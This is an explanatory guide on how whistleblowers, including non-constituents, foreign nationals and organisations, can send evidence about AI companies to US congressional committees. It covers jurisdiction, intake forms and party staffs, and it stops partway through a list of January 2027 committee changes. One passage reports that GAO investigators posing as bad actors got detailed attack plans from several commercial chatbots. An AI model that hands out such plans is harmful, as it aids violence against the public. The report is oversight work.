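# Whistleblower reports to US congressional committees about AI companies, including reports from non-constituents

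## What does it mean to blow the whistle to Congress?

To blow the whistle to Congress is to give a member or committee of the House or Senate evidence of wrongdoing that they would probably not see otherwise. The whistleblower usually works, or used to work, for the organisation at fault, which is often part of the federal government. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said in an interview his office published as *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* (2025) that anybody can be a whistleblower, but that most of those he deals with come from government and only some from the private sector. People who report on AI companies mostly come from the private sector, which matters because Congress wrote its best-known whistleblower statute for federal employees.

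A whistleblower is someone who discloses evidence of wrongdoing, whether or not anyone punishes them for it. This broad definition comes from *Whistleblowing 101*, by the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a nonpartisan House office that advises congressional staff on whistleblower cases. The disclosure is the information the whistleblower passes on. Retaliation is the harm that an employer or others inflict because of the disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or a smear campaign that shuts the person out of their field.

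### Offices, committees and the two staffs

Congress has no single point of contact. Each representative and senator runs a personal office, with staff in Washington and in the home district or state, who serve that member and the member's constituents (the people who live there). Committees are separate bodies. Each chamber's rules assign every committee a set of subjects, called its jurisdiction. Committee staff spend much of their time on oversight, which means examining how agencies, programmes and industries behave and whether the law needs to change.

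The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed congressional staff and advocacy groups for *Whistleblowers* (2019). They said whistleblowers typically approach oversight committees, their own representatives and senators, or authorizing committees, which write the laws under which agencies operate. Some work with several offices at once. GAO was studying federal employees, but people from technology companies face the same choice. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee, worked with offices that had focused on technology oversight and whose members sat on the relevant committees, according to *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022), a guide from The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers.

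A committee has, in effect, two staffs. Majority staff work for the chair, who comes from the party that controls the chamber. Minority staff work for the ranking member, the senior member of the other party. The chair largely decides what the committee investigates, which hearings it holds and whether it moves towards a subpoena. The ranking member can receive a disclosure, write letters, ask questions at hearings and publish findings, but normally cannot compel anyone to answer. Either staff may open an email sent to "the committee", and they need not show it to the other. If party control of a chamber changes when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, the former minority staff, who could only ask for documents, will work for a chair who can demand them.

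### Asking for help and offering evidence

Most people who write to a member of Congress want something done for them. Congress calls this work casework. When a constituent has trouble with a Social Security claim, a veteran's benefit or an immigration application, the member's staff take it up with the agency. According to *Casework in a Congressional Office*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Petersen and Eckman, 2023), staff can ask for a status report, urge prompt consideration, arrange an appointment or call for the agency to reconsider a decision. They cannot force the agency to speed up or decide in the constituent's favour, although Petersen and Eckman note that much of the public believes they can.

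A disclosure differs from a request for casework. Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes to her senator. If she asks for help with a delayed work permit, that is casework, and the help would benefit her. If she writes that her employer hid the results of a safety test from a federal agency, that is a disclosure, and its value is as evidence that Congress or the public could use. If she adds that the company has dismissed her for objecting and asks the senator to step in, her email is both a disclosure and a request for casework.

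Staff have practical reasons to distinguish whistleblower matters from casework. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds explains in *Guidance for Members on Working with Whistleblowers* that whistleblower matters can last much longer because staff have to investigate them, and that they call for extra precautions because of the risk of retaliation. Following the standard casework routine can also harm a whistleblower. Under the Privacy Act, an agency generally needs a constituent's signed release before it can answer a congressional inquiry about that person. This is harmless in a benefits claim, but if an agency employee has secretly reported her own managers, the agency would learn from the form who had complained.

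In a user survey reported in the Ombuds's *2025 Annual Report* (Devine, Jones and colleagues, 2025), one respondent said it was difficult to recognise which correspondence counts as a potential whistleblower complaint. Of the 107 House staff who answered the survey, 64 percent worked in district offices and 17 percent for a committee. Only 15 percent of those surveyed replied, so the figures do not measure where disclosures arrive, but they suggest that people whose main job is casework do a good deal of the handling.

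### What Congress can do with a disclosure

Congress wants information from insiders because it has trouble finding it alone. A committee cannot ask for a document it does not know exists, and a private company has no general duty to tell Congress what its engineers are worried about. An insider can say which test was run, who saw the results and what the file is called. *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress*, from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, therefore advises people not to send documents in their first message, and to draw up a list, or "roadmap", of documents that Congress can request itself.

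The request usually begins as a letter to the company from a member or a committee chair, with questions and a date for the reply. Any member can send one, and the company can decline to answer, though it may then face publicity and further action by the committee. A committee can also hold a hearing, where members question executives, outside experts or the whistleblower, usually in public. Both letters and hearings can be backed by a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over records, but only a committee, or a chair acting under its rules, can issue one.

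Staff may also refer the disclosure to another committee, a regulator or an inspector general (the independent watchdog inside a federal agency) if they think that body is better placed to act. The office does not have to drop the matter after referring it. According to *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers*, from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a House office may run its own investigation while the executive branch pursues the same allegation, for instance to work out what a remedial law should contain.

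Congress's power to legislate is especially important for AI. Regulators and prosecutors need a rule that somebody may have broken, but Congress can hear that a company is doing something dangerous and legal, and conclude that the law should change. A congressional committee may therefore be the most suitable federal body for an AI researcher whose complaint is that no rule exists.

No rule requires congressional offices to work with whistleblowers, and they have far more work than time, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns in its advice to the public. In July 2025, one senator said on the Senate floor, "My door is open to anyone," but added that he would not jump at every allegation (Congressional Record, 2025).

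### What Congress cannot do

Congress makes laws but does not try cases. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court described law enforcement and trials as functions of the executive and the courts. A committee that uncovers a crime can publish the evidence and send it to the Justice Department, but the department decides whether to prosecute. If someone defies a committee's subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt, and prosecutors then decide whether to bring a criminal charge.

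The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises House offices that Congress has no legal obligation to pass on whistleblowers' criminal allegations or act on them. Telling Congress about a crime therefore does not necessarily amount to reporting it to the authorities.

A committee cannot award damages to a whistleblower who has lost a job, or order the employer to take them back. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, explains that whistleblowers may obtain reinstatement, back pay and legal fees after proving retaliation, in an administrative hearing under some statutes and before a jury under others. Members can still apply pressure, and it sometimes seems to work. Grassley helped restore the careers of at least 16 whistleblowers within a year, by his office's own count in *Grassley Celebrates Sunshine Week, Highlights Righteous Fight for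 Transparency*. Those 16 worked for federal agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service and the FBI, which depend on Congress for their budgets. A senator who asks a private AI developer to rehire a dismissed researcher has much less leverage, because Congress does not control the company's budget.

Congressional staff are also not the whistleblower's lawyers. They cannot give a source legal advice, although they may suggest that the source consult a lawyer before sharing restricted documents. They work for a member or a committee, whose interests can differ from the source's. For example, a chair may want a public hearing when the source wants to stay unnoticed.

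### Two meanings of "whistleblower"

In ordinary speech, "whistleblower" has a broad meaning. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds describes whistleblowers as people who disclose threats to the public interest. The National Whistleblower Center's *What is a Whistleblower?* does not require the person to be an insider, as long as the information about wrongdoing would otherwise have stayed unknown. But the Center, an advocacy group, cautions that anyone who wants legal protection has to meet the definitions and follow the procedures in the statutes.

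Those definitions are narrower in two ways: they specify who the person must be, and they specify what the disclosure must be about. The Whistleblower Protection Act, the main law for the executive branch, shows both. It covers employees, former employees and job applicants in most of that branch. They must reasonably believe that their information is evidence of one of the following:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
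- gross mismanagement
- a gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The last item is the most relevant to AI, because a federal employee who reports a substantial and specific danger does not also have to show that it breaks a law. The Act does not cover employees of private companies, however, so AI researchers who work for them lack this protection. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that there is no federal whistleblower statute specifically for technology workers. They may be able to use laws written for other purposes, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers hazards at work, or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers corporate fraud.

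If an engineer tells a Senate committee that her company will release a model after cutting short the tests for dangerous capabilities, she is a whistleblower in the broad sense, and the committee may be very glad to hear from her. But it is doubtful that any federal statute would treat her as one if no statute required the tests, nobody had misled investors and the workplace itself was safe. If her company had lied to its shareholders about the tests, she might have a claim, even though the danger to the public would be no greater.

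The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 as S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House, attempts to close this gap. It would forbid retaliation against employees who expose AI security flaws, violations of law or dangerous practices, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*.

Whether a congressional office will accept a report is one question. Whether the law protects the person who made it is another.

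### The Whistleblower Ombuds

In January 2019, the House used its rules for the new Congress to establish the office whose guidance appears throughout this subject. In 2020, its first working year, the office ran 82 trainings and answered 60 inquiries from House offices about particular cases, as Devine, Jones and Whitty (2020) record in *Annual Report 2020*. By 2025 it had four employees and gave 258 consultations on individual cases to 136 offices, a little over a quarter of the House, Devine and colleagues report. A lapse in funding closed it from 1 October to 12 November that year.

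The Ombuds serves congressional staff. It trains them, helps them design intake procedures (how an office receives, records and first screens a submission) and advises them confidentially on difficult cases. It does not investigate and cannot receive disclosures, so someone who sends it evidence has not yet reached anyone who can act on it. Its *Resources for Whistleblowers* page offers the public general guidance, a directory of House offices and committee jurisdictions, and lists of support organisations and of government bodies that do take reports.

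The Senate appears to have no equivalent office. The House's arrangement would not extend to it, because each chamber by longstanding practice determines its own housekeeping (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Senate Report 119-38*). The Senate does have a Whistleblower Protection Caucus, which Grassley and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, co-chaired as of March 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, and membership does not commit a senator to take up any particular case. Staff from several committees told GAO that direct experience was important for learning to work with whistleblowers, so a source could reasonably ask a Senate office early on whether anyone there has handled such a case.

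## Can someone submit evidence to a member or committee that does not represent them?

Yes, people can send evidence to a congressional committee wherever they live, and no House or Senate rule appears to restrict submissions by residence. Committees do not have constituents, and their staff want to know whether an allegation falls within the committee's jurisdiction and whether the chair or ranking member is likely to be interested. A member's personal office may also accept evidence from a non-constituent, but it is harder for non-constituents to reach because its budget, habits and often its website favour people who live in the district or state.

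### Committees

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds publishes a *Template Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* for House offices and a secure web form that committees can put on their sites. The office tells committees that they may hear from "whistleblowers or other concerned individuals". When it offers a similar form for the websites of members, who unlike committees have constituents, it refers to "whistleblower constituents or other sources".

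In an intake chart accompanying its *Best Practices for Working with Whistleblowers* (2025), the Ombuds advises staff to collect six facts: the person's name, contact details, employer and employment status, the issue, where else the person has reported it, and what they hope Congress will do. Staff then ask whether the matter is within the office's jurisdiction and whether it could be a priority. The six facts do not include where the person lives. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds (2022) included an address in an earlier list of information that offices typically collect, but it listed the address with age, salary and work history as personal data for the office to protect.

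All of this is advice, so a chair could adopt a stricter practice, but there seems to be little reason to. Much of the American AI industry is in or around San Francisco, so a committee that listened only to its own members' constituents might hear from almost nobody.

At least one committee chair has invited evidence in broad terms similar to the Ombuds's. When the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee opened a whistleblower page, its then chairman, Peter DeFazio, said it was for "anyone who has information to share", including people who wished to stay anonymous (Transport Topics, *House Transportation Panel Seeks Whistleblower Input*). His statement does not bind other committees.

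The House also funds committees and personal offices separately. Each representative has an allowance for staff, travel and office costs, which by statute supports the member's duties "to the district from which elected". Under the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023, last updated June 2026), members may not spend this allowance on committee expenses or use committee resources for their own representational work. The tie to a district therefore applies to personal office funds and not to committee funds.

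A committee chair has a personal office and a committee staff, often with separate web forms. The personal office may refer a non-constituent who writes to it to their own members of Congress, while the same message sent to the committee would go to staff whose job is to read it.

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests five grounds on which a whistleblower might choose an office: its jurisdiction, its history with the issue, its stated interest in the topic, its record with whistleblowers, and whether it belongs to the whistleblower's own delegation in Congress. The list uses "and/or", so a whistleblower can reasonably choose an office on any of the first four grounds, even if it is outside their delegation.

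### The written rules on people outside the district

The House has the strictest rule. In their *Joint Guidance Regarding Redistricting* (2021), the Committee on Ethics and the Committee on House Administration told members that they generally may not use official resources for casework for people who live outside their district. Members may use official funds to refer these people to their own representative or senators. The committees issued the guidance while states were redrawing district boundaries, when members might have been tempted to help people who would soon be their voters.

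The Committee on Ethics had already taken this position in its ethics manual, where it also asked for "particular care" in helping non-constituents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Casework in Congressional Offices* (2021).

But the House rule applies to casework, not disclosures. If an engineer in Seattle emails a representative from Ohio evidence that her employer hid the results of a safety test from a federal agency, the representative who reads it is learning about a federal problem. The Committee on House Administration counts the legislative process, the general functions of Congress and "Federal issues of public concern" among the official duties that a member's allowance can support. Even the 2021 guidance allowed this kind of work. Members could not use official resources to court people in neighbouring districts, but they could use them to work on redistricting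 as a subject of federal legislation, as they would on any other policy matter.

If the engineer also asks the Ohio member to stop her employer from retaliating, that part of her email looks much more like casework. The Ombuds tells members that they may hear from constituents "or other sources" who want support against retaliation, which suggests it sees nothing improper in such a request. But the Ombuds only gives advice, while the two committees behind the 2021 guidance regulate members' conduct and use of official money. Their guidance does not mention whistleblowers. A cautious office might keep the evidence and send the request for help to the engineer's own representative.

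The written rules give senators more freedom. Senate Rule XLIII, which governs how senators help people with federal agencies, calls the person asking for help a "petitioner". The Congressional Research Service takes this as recognition that some petitioners will live in other states. Similarly, Petersen and Eckman write that members may help at the request of a "constituent or petitioner". But the rule forbids senators from giving help on the basis of political contributions, or of services to organisations in which the senator has a political, personal or financial interest.

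Neither chamber strictly defines who is eligible for casework. The Congressional Research Service gives several examples of outsiders who may turn to an office:

- people abroad who want to immigrate to the United States
- relatives or other concerned people who live elsewhere but write on behalf of a constituent
- local governments and businesses affected by federal laws or regulations
- nonprofits seeking federal grants or other assistance

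The second of these could be useful to a whistleblower. If the engineer in Seattle is afraid to contact her own representative, a friend in another state can do it for her, and the office would still be helping a constituent.

The House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022) also quotes an older, broader view of a legislator's job. Senator Paul Douglas wrote in 1952 that legislators have a sound ethical basis for representing "constituents and other citizens" in their dealings with officials. A subcommittee he chaired thought legislators could serve as an informal board of inspectors over the administration. Legislators acting as inspectors would have little reason to care where a tip comes from. However, the Ethics Committee's own promise of fairness covers only constituents. It says that a member's obligations are to all constituents equally, whatever their party or donations.

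### Why personal offices favour constituents anyway

Personal offices that turn away evidence from non-constituents are usually following custom. People have long taken their problems with the government to the member who represents them. In Advisory Opinion No. 1, the House Committee on Ethics described the representative as the individual's "most proximate connection with his Government". Offices hire and train staff to handle constituents' problems, and many of the staff who open the mail have never handled anything else.

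Members also have to win elections. Petersen and Eckman note that some people regard casework as a way to build political support among constituents. Time spent on a local veteran's pension is more likely to win a vote than time spent on a non-constituent's evidence about an AI company, although that evidence might lead to a good hearing.

Courtesy between members has a similar effect. A representative who takes up a complaint from another district may seem to imply that her colleague there is not doing his job. Referring the person to that colleague avoids the awkwardness. The 2021 guidance permits such a referral but does not require it, so an office that wants the evidence can keep it.

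Many members' general contact forms ask for a home address, and some refuse a message if the ZIP code (the American postcode) is outside the district. Offices choose these settings themselves. They have reasons unrelated to whistleblowing to sort people by address. House members may not send unsolicited mass communications outside their districts or buy contact lists that include people whose main home is elsewhere, other than government officials. But a ZIP code filter runs before anyone reads the message, so it blocks evidence of a crime along with ordinary opinion mail.

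A separate whistleblower form can avoid this problem. Representative Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, has a whistleblower page with no stated residence requirement and accepts anonymous disclosures through it. A non-constituent rejected by the ordinary form can look for a page like this, call the office and ask who handles oversight, or go to the committee instead. Entering someone else's local address is a bad idea, because staff who find out will know the source lied before they have read any of the evidence.

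### No right to a reply

A person who submits evidence has no right to an answer. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not oblige policymakers to listen or respond to petitioners. The Ombuds warns that no office has to work with whistleblowers, and notes that members have broad discretion over how much help they give, even to constituents. Constituents are still more likely to get a reply.

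Non-constituents can improve their odds by explaining in the first few lines why they chose this office, for example because the member sits on the committee with jurisdiction or has already written to the company about the same issue. A caseworker who sees only an out-of-state address will probably refer the message elsewhere. If the first line mentions the member's letter to the company, the caseworker is more likely to pass the message to a colleague who works on technology.

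### Who else may submit

**Foreign nationals** can send evidence too. Those who live in the United States, including the many AI researchers on work visas, are constituents of their local representative even if they cannot vote. Those who live abroad cannot rely on the constitutional right to petition, because the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A committee can still read what they send. In May 2018, the Senate Judiciary Committee took testimony from Christopher Wylie, a Canadian who had worked in London on the data operation behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data.

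Former employees are in much the same position as current ones. The Ombuds suggests that staff ask about employment status only to record it. Former employees may no longer have access to documents, but they can still say which ones exist and where they are.

**Outside researchers** can be "concerned individuals" without inside knowledge. A university researcher who finds that a public model gives detailed help with a dangerous task can send a committee the results and the method. Staff may find this easier to use than an insider's account, because another expert can repeat the test. The researcher will have less to offer on what the company knew, or when.

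**Organisations** often write to Congress, and they can include evidence of wrongdoing. An American charity should keep the evidence separate from any campaign for legislation, because urging members to vote for a particular bill is lobbying, which federal tax law limits for charities.

**Competitors** may also submit evidence. Staff will wonder about the motive, so a competitor should state its interest at the start. A rival's evidence can be self-serving and also true, especially if it consists of documents that the committee can request itself. A company that makes political donations needs to be particularly careful. Under the House manual, members should not let a person's status as a contributor affect their decision to help, and the Senate rule forbids help on the basis of contributions.

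A lawyer can approach an office on behalf of an unnamed client and relay questions and answers between the client and staff. This lets the client find out whether the office is interested before deciding how much to reveal. Staff may still want to speak to the client eventually, since the lawyer cannot testify as a witness to what the client saw.

**Anonymous senders** are welcome at some offices, including Walberg's, but he warns that anonymity may limit what his office can do. If staff cannot reach a sender, they cannot ask follow-up questions to check the facts. They also cannot consult the sender and get their agreement before acting on the disclosure, as the Ombuds advises, so they have to guess whether a letter to the company would expose the sender. An anonymous sender can ease both problems by providing an email address that does not reveal their name.

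These answers come mostly from the absence of any prohibition, along with the Ombuds's broad wording and what offices have done in the past. That is enough for someone who only wants to hand over evidence, but not for someone who also expects legal protection, because each whistleblower statute defines whom it covers.

### The same evidence from three senders

Suppose three parties have the same internal memo showing that an AI company withheld the results of a safety test from a federal agency. The first is a researcher at the company who lives in San Francisco. The second is her colleague, a British citizen at the company's London office. The third is an AI safety nonprofit in Washington, D.C., which got the memo from an employee.

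| | Researcher in San Francisco | Colleague in London | Nonprofit in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee with jurisdiction | Open | Open | Open |
| Own members of Congress | One representative and two senators | None | One delegate, who cannot vote on the House floor, and no senators |
| Other members' personal offices | Possible, but they may refer her to her own members | Possible, but they have no member to refer him to | Possible, especially if the member works on AI |

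The researcher has the most options. Her own representative and senators have good reason to read her message, and they can help her if the company retaliates. But she might hesitate to go to them first, because large AI companies are important employers in San Francisco, and the company's managers and many of its staff may be constituents of the same member. If one of her senators sits on the relevant committee, she can approach that senator as both a constituent and a source. Otherwise, her best choice is probably to send the evidence to the committee and ask her own members for help with any retaliation against her. If she writes to a representative from another state who has criticised the company, that representative's office may well tell her to contact her own representative.

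Her colleague in London should start with the committee. He will struggle with any form that requires an American address, and the usual referral to "their own Representative or Senators" would not help him. If he were an American living abroad, he could usually vote in the state where he last lived and ask the offices there for help. House rules for the 2025–2026 Congress allow witnesses from outside government to testify remotely if the majority leader approves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. The new House will adopt its own rules in January 2027, so he would need to check whether this option still exists.

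He should also make the American connection obvious. A committee is likely to pursue a memo about a US agency regardless of who sends it. If his evidence were about a promise the company made to the British government, staff might reasonably suggest he contact a British regulator or his Member of Parliament.

The nonprofit can go straight to committee staff, and its location hardly matters. It may already know some of them from its work on AI policy. It is the sender most likely to be asked how it got the memo. The Ombuds's intake chart prompts staff to ask how a source obtained the evidence and whether its further use is restricted, and an organisation with a second-hand document may not be able to answer these questions fully. Staff will probably ask to speak to the employee who supplied it. The nonprofit should therefore find out before its first meeting whether that employee agrees to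 the disclosure and would talk to Congress.

If all three send the same memo to one committee, they shouldn't expect staff to count it as three pieces of evidence. The researcher and her colleague can add more by writing separate accounts of what they saw, such as who ran the test and who decided to withhold the results.

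## Which committees take allegations about AI companies, and through what channels?

No standing committee of Congress is dedicated to AI, and well over a dozen can claim some jurisdiction over it. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wrote in September 2026 that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). People with evidence about an AI company therefore must work out which committee deals with the kind of harm they have seen.

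| Allegation | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models, harm to consumers | Commerce; Judiciary | Energy and Commerce |
| Cyber incidents, including AI agents that break into other systems | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| Lies to investors | Banking | Financial Services |
| Restricted chips reaching China | Banking | Foreign Affairs; the select committee on China |
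| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Use by intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Federal purchases of AI | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Oversight and Government Reform |
| Federal AI research, standards and testing | Commerce | Science, Space, and Technology |

These are starting points, because committee jurisdictions overlap. Three recent bills about dangerous models went to four House committees. In November 2026, two House members introduced a bill that would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous system went to the Homeland Security Committee,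 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A bill to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence went to House Oversight, and its Senate counterpart went to Commerce, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### Matching the allegation to a committee

Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce are the natural first choices for a complaint about an unsafe product. Both oversee the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims to consumers. Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair Senate Commerce from January, published AI principles in October that include continuous testing and reporting of serious failures, according to International Business Times' *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. Senate Judiciary is a reasonable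 alternative if the allegation involves a crime, anticompetitive conduct or liability for harm.

Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, has promised that one of her first hearings will be on AI risks. She had asked GAO to find out whether terrorists could use commercial chatbots. GAO's investigators posed as bad actors and got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in each case within 12 hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. GAO cautioned that the details were not new and that many were already online, but found that the chatbots had cut weeks of planning to hours. Hassan also told NHPR that she wants to stop companies from releasing models until they have proved that their safeguards work (*Hassan says AI regulation, investigating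 tech outages will be top priorities*, 2026). An employee who knows that one of these companies ignored earlier warnings about its safeguards would have evidence relevant to the hearing she plans.

The same committee's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can investigate well beyond government agencies. In April 2024 it heard a Boeing engineer, Sam Salehpour, testify that the company had taken shortcuts in building its 787 airliner. Boeing is a private company, so the hearing is an encouraging precedent for AI employees, although AI developers, unlike aircraft makers, mostly do not answer to a safety regulator.

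House Oversight can also investigate almost any subject under House rules, and its regular remit covers the running of the federal government, including what agencies buy. In April 2026, one of its subcommittees held a roundtable on AI at which members raised federal workers' use of chatbots with sensitive data, fake pornographic images, military AI and the possibility that the AI race would end in humanity's destruction, according to Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The committee is therefore among those least likely to reject an AI allegation as off topic. But it has many other subjects to investigate, so a narrower committee may give a technical disclosure more attention.

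The House Science Committee is one committee that takes allegations about AI companies. It oversees almost all federal research, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where AI models are tested. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, represents part of Silicon Valley, so some AI employees are her constituents. At a subcommittee hearing in January 2026, she pressed the White House science adviser on whether agencies were still paying for Grok after it had generated sexual images of people without their consent, as Lima-Strong (2026) records in *Transcript*.

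The right committee sometimes depends more on the agency involved than on the type of harm. If an AI company hid a failed safety test from the Pentagon, the two Armed Services committees are the obvious recipients. If it hid the test from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, House Science and Senate Commerce make more sense. If the customer was an intelligence agency, the disclosure probably belongs with the Intelligence committees. Anything classified must go through separate channels, never a web form.

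Several committees can work on the same subject, as they did with chip exports. In early December 2026, Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, amid concern that restricted chips had reached China. House Foreign Affairs and the select committee on China led a closed-door interview, and Senate Banking, which is responsible for export controls, held a public hearing on 3 December. House Intelligence had also planned to join the interview, but the Republican majority removed it. Republicans said the committee would hold a separate classified session, but a Democratic spokesperson said its chair had not formally requested one, according to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026).

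Senate Banking also takes allegations that an AI company deceived its investors, as does House Financial Services. Employees sometimes overlook this route because they think of their evidence as being about safety. If executives told investors that a model had passed tests it had failed, Senate Banking and Senate Commerce may both be interested in the same documents.

### What the forms ask for

Committees and members have set up several channels for whistleblowers, but most are meant for government employees. The two forms below are the most useful to compare, because only one suits a report about a private company. Offices can change their forms at any time, so each column gives the date of the copy. The copy of the House form shows its section headings but not every question.

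| | House Oversight Democrats, 25 May 2026 | Senate Homeland Security Democrats, 24 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Corporate or government corruption, abuse of power, waste and fraud; illegal mass firings; the Epstein case | Waste, fraud or abuse connected with an agency |
| Name and contact details | Sender may stay anonymous | Not marked as required |
| Address | Has a section for it | No field |
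| Government agency | No section heading | Required |
| Employment | Has a section for it | Relationship to the agency, job title, duties and dates |
| Contractor and contract | No section heading | Names, dates and the specific contract or project |
| Earlier reports | Has a section on other offices | Required yes or no, then details |
| Retaliation | No section heading | Yes or no, then details |
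| Lawyer | Has a section for it | Whether the sender has legal help |
| Result wanted | No section heading | Has a field for it |
| Other route offered | Signal | None on the form |

The House Oversight Democrats' tip line, *Report Potential Wrongdoing*, is the better fit for most AI company employees because it explicitly invites information about corporate corruption and states no requirement that the information involve a federal agency. The staff recommend Signal, an encrypted messaging app, as the most secure way to reach them. They also tell senders to avoid their employer's devices and networks and not to write during working hours.

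The form's address section may worry a non-constituent. It seems to come from a template for ordinary constituent mail, since the form also describes telephone options for "constituents who are hard of hearing". Because people can submit the form anonymously, they should not need to live in a particular place to use it.

The Senate committee's *Anonymous Whistleblower Disclosure Form* is more thorough, but it suits someone inside the government. Senders must enter a subject, name an agency, summarise the waste, fraud or abuse, and state whether they have already reported it. The form offers four options for their connection to the agency: current employee, former employee, contractor or job applicant. The menu of titles, which runs from Airman to Fleet Admiral, also suggests that the form was not designed for machine learning researchers. The committee's April 2026 version had the same fields.

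An engineer whose company sells AI to the Pentagon can easily fill in this form by naming the Defense Department, choosing "contractor" and giving the contract number. Her colleague who works on a consumer chatbot has no obvious agency to name. He could enter the agency that should have received the information and explain in the first line of his summary that the allegation concerns a private company, but he should not select a connection with the agency that he does not have. If no agency fits, he would do better to call the committee and ask for the staff who handle technology oversight.

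### Other channels, and none for AI

Senate Democrats opened a separate whistleblower portal in February 2025 for reports of wrongdoing, abuses of power and threats to public safety. The last category could easily cover AI. But Sen. Gary Peters' *Peters & Schumer Announce New Portal for Whistleblowers* shows that he and Chuck Schumer addressed their accompanying letter to federal employees and public servants. The letter also cited the Whistleblower Protection Act, which does not protect employees of private AI companies. In an August 2026 copy of the Senate Democrats' whistleblower page, the stated purpose was to "hold the administration accountable".

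Ron Johnson, the Wisconsin Republican who chairs the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations until January, lists a dedicated email address on his whistleblower page (copy of 30 May 2026). His channel is more open to an AI company employee than the Senate form because he does not restrict the subject or ask the sender to name an agency. But an email has no prompts, so the first message needs to explain what happened, how the sender knows and why the matter falls within the subcommittee's jurisdiction.

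Chuck Grassley, the Senate Judiciary chair until January, also has a whistleblower page. In a June 2026 copy of his website, the link to it appeared under "Contact" rather than in the list of constituent services, a small sign that his office treats whistleblowing as separate from helping Iowans. He is a particularly promising recipient for reports from employees of AI companies because he introduced the Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

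The Committee on House Administration's *Whistleblower Support* page, in a copy from 5 October 2026, gives separate contact details for reports about federal elections, Capitol security and the running of the legislative branch. Senders can stay anonymous, and the staff have trained with the Whistleblower Ombuds. Given those subjects, an allegation about an AI company would belong there only in unusual cases, for instance if the company had sold faulty software to the Library of Congress.

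None of these channels mentions AI. Another committee may have a channel that does, and new chairs could easily add one in January, so it is worth checking the relevant committee's website before using a general form.

### Separate channels for each party

A committee's majority and minority staffs don't have to share what they receive with each other, and the House Oversight Democrats promise not to share submissions with Republicans. No question on the Senate Homeland Security form mentions a party, so a sender who cares which staff will read a report may want to ask before submitting it.

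The separation helps some whistleblowers. An employee with evidence about a company close to the Trump administration may trust Democrats more, and one who thinks Democrats want to over-regulate the industry may prefer Johnson or Grassley. But the separation also limits how the evidence can be used, because Republican chairs control subpoenas until January and may never learn of a disclosure made to Democrats.

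The majority can also exclude members who want to help. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that when Republicans removed House Intelligence from the Huang interview, Democratic sources said their party had no part in the decision. If someone had given evidence only to that committee's Democrats, those members would have lost their chance to raise it with Huang that week.

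Sending the disclosure to both parties is often sensible if the sender wants a broad investigation. Views on AI in Congress do not split neatly by party. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs Senate Commerce until January, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, and several Republicans publicly questioned Nvidia's decision to reinstate Huang after he had resigned. Support from both parties also makes it harder for a company to dismiss the evidence as political. But involving both parties means more people know about the disclosure, so a source worried about exposure could start with one office and agree with its staff on when to bring in the other party.

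### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). No chairmanship is official until the new Congress convenes on 3 January. For House chairs, a Democratic steering committee makes recommendations, all House Democrats vote, and the full House then confirms the list (The Rio Times, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026).

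As of early December 2026, these were the likely changes at some of the committees most relevant to AI:

- Senate Homeland Security: Maggie Hassan replaces Rand Paul
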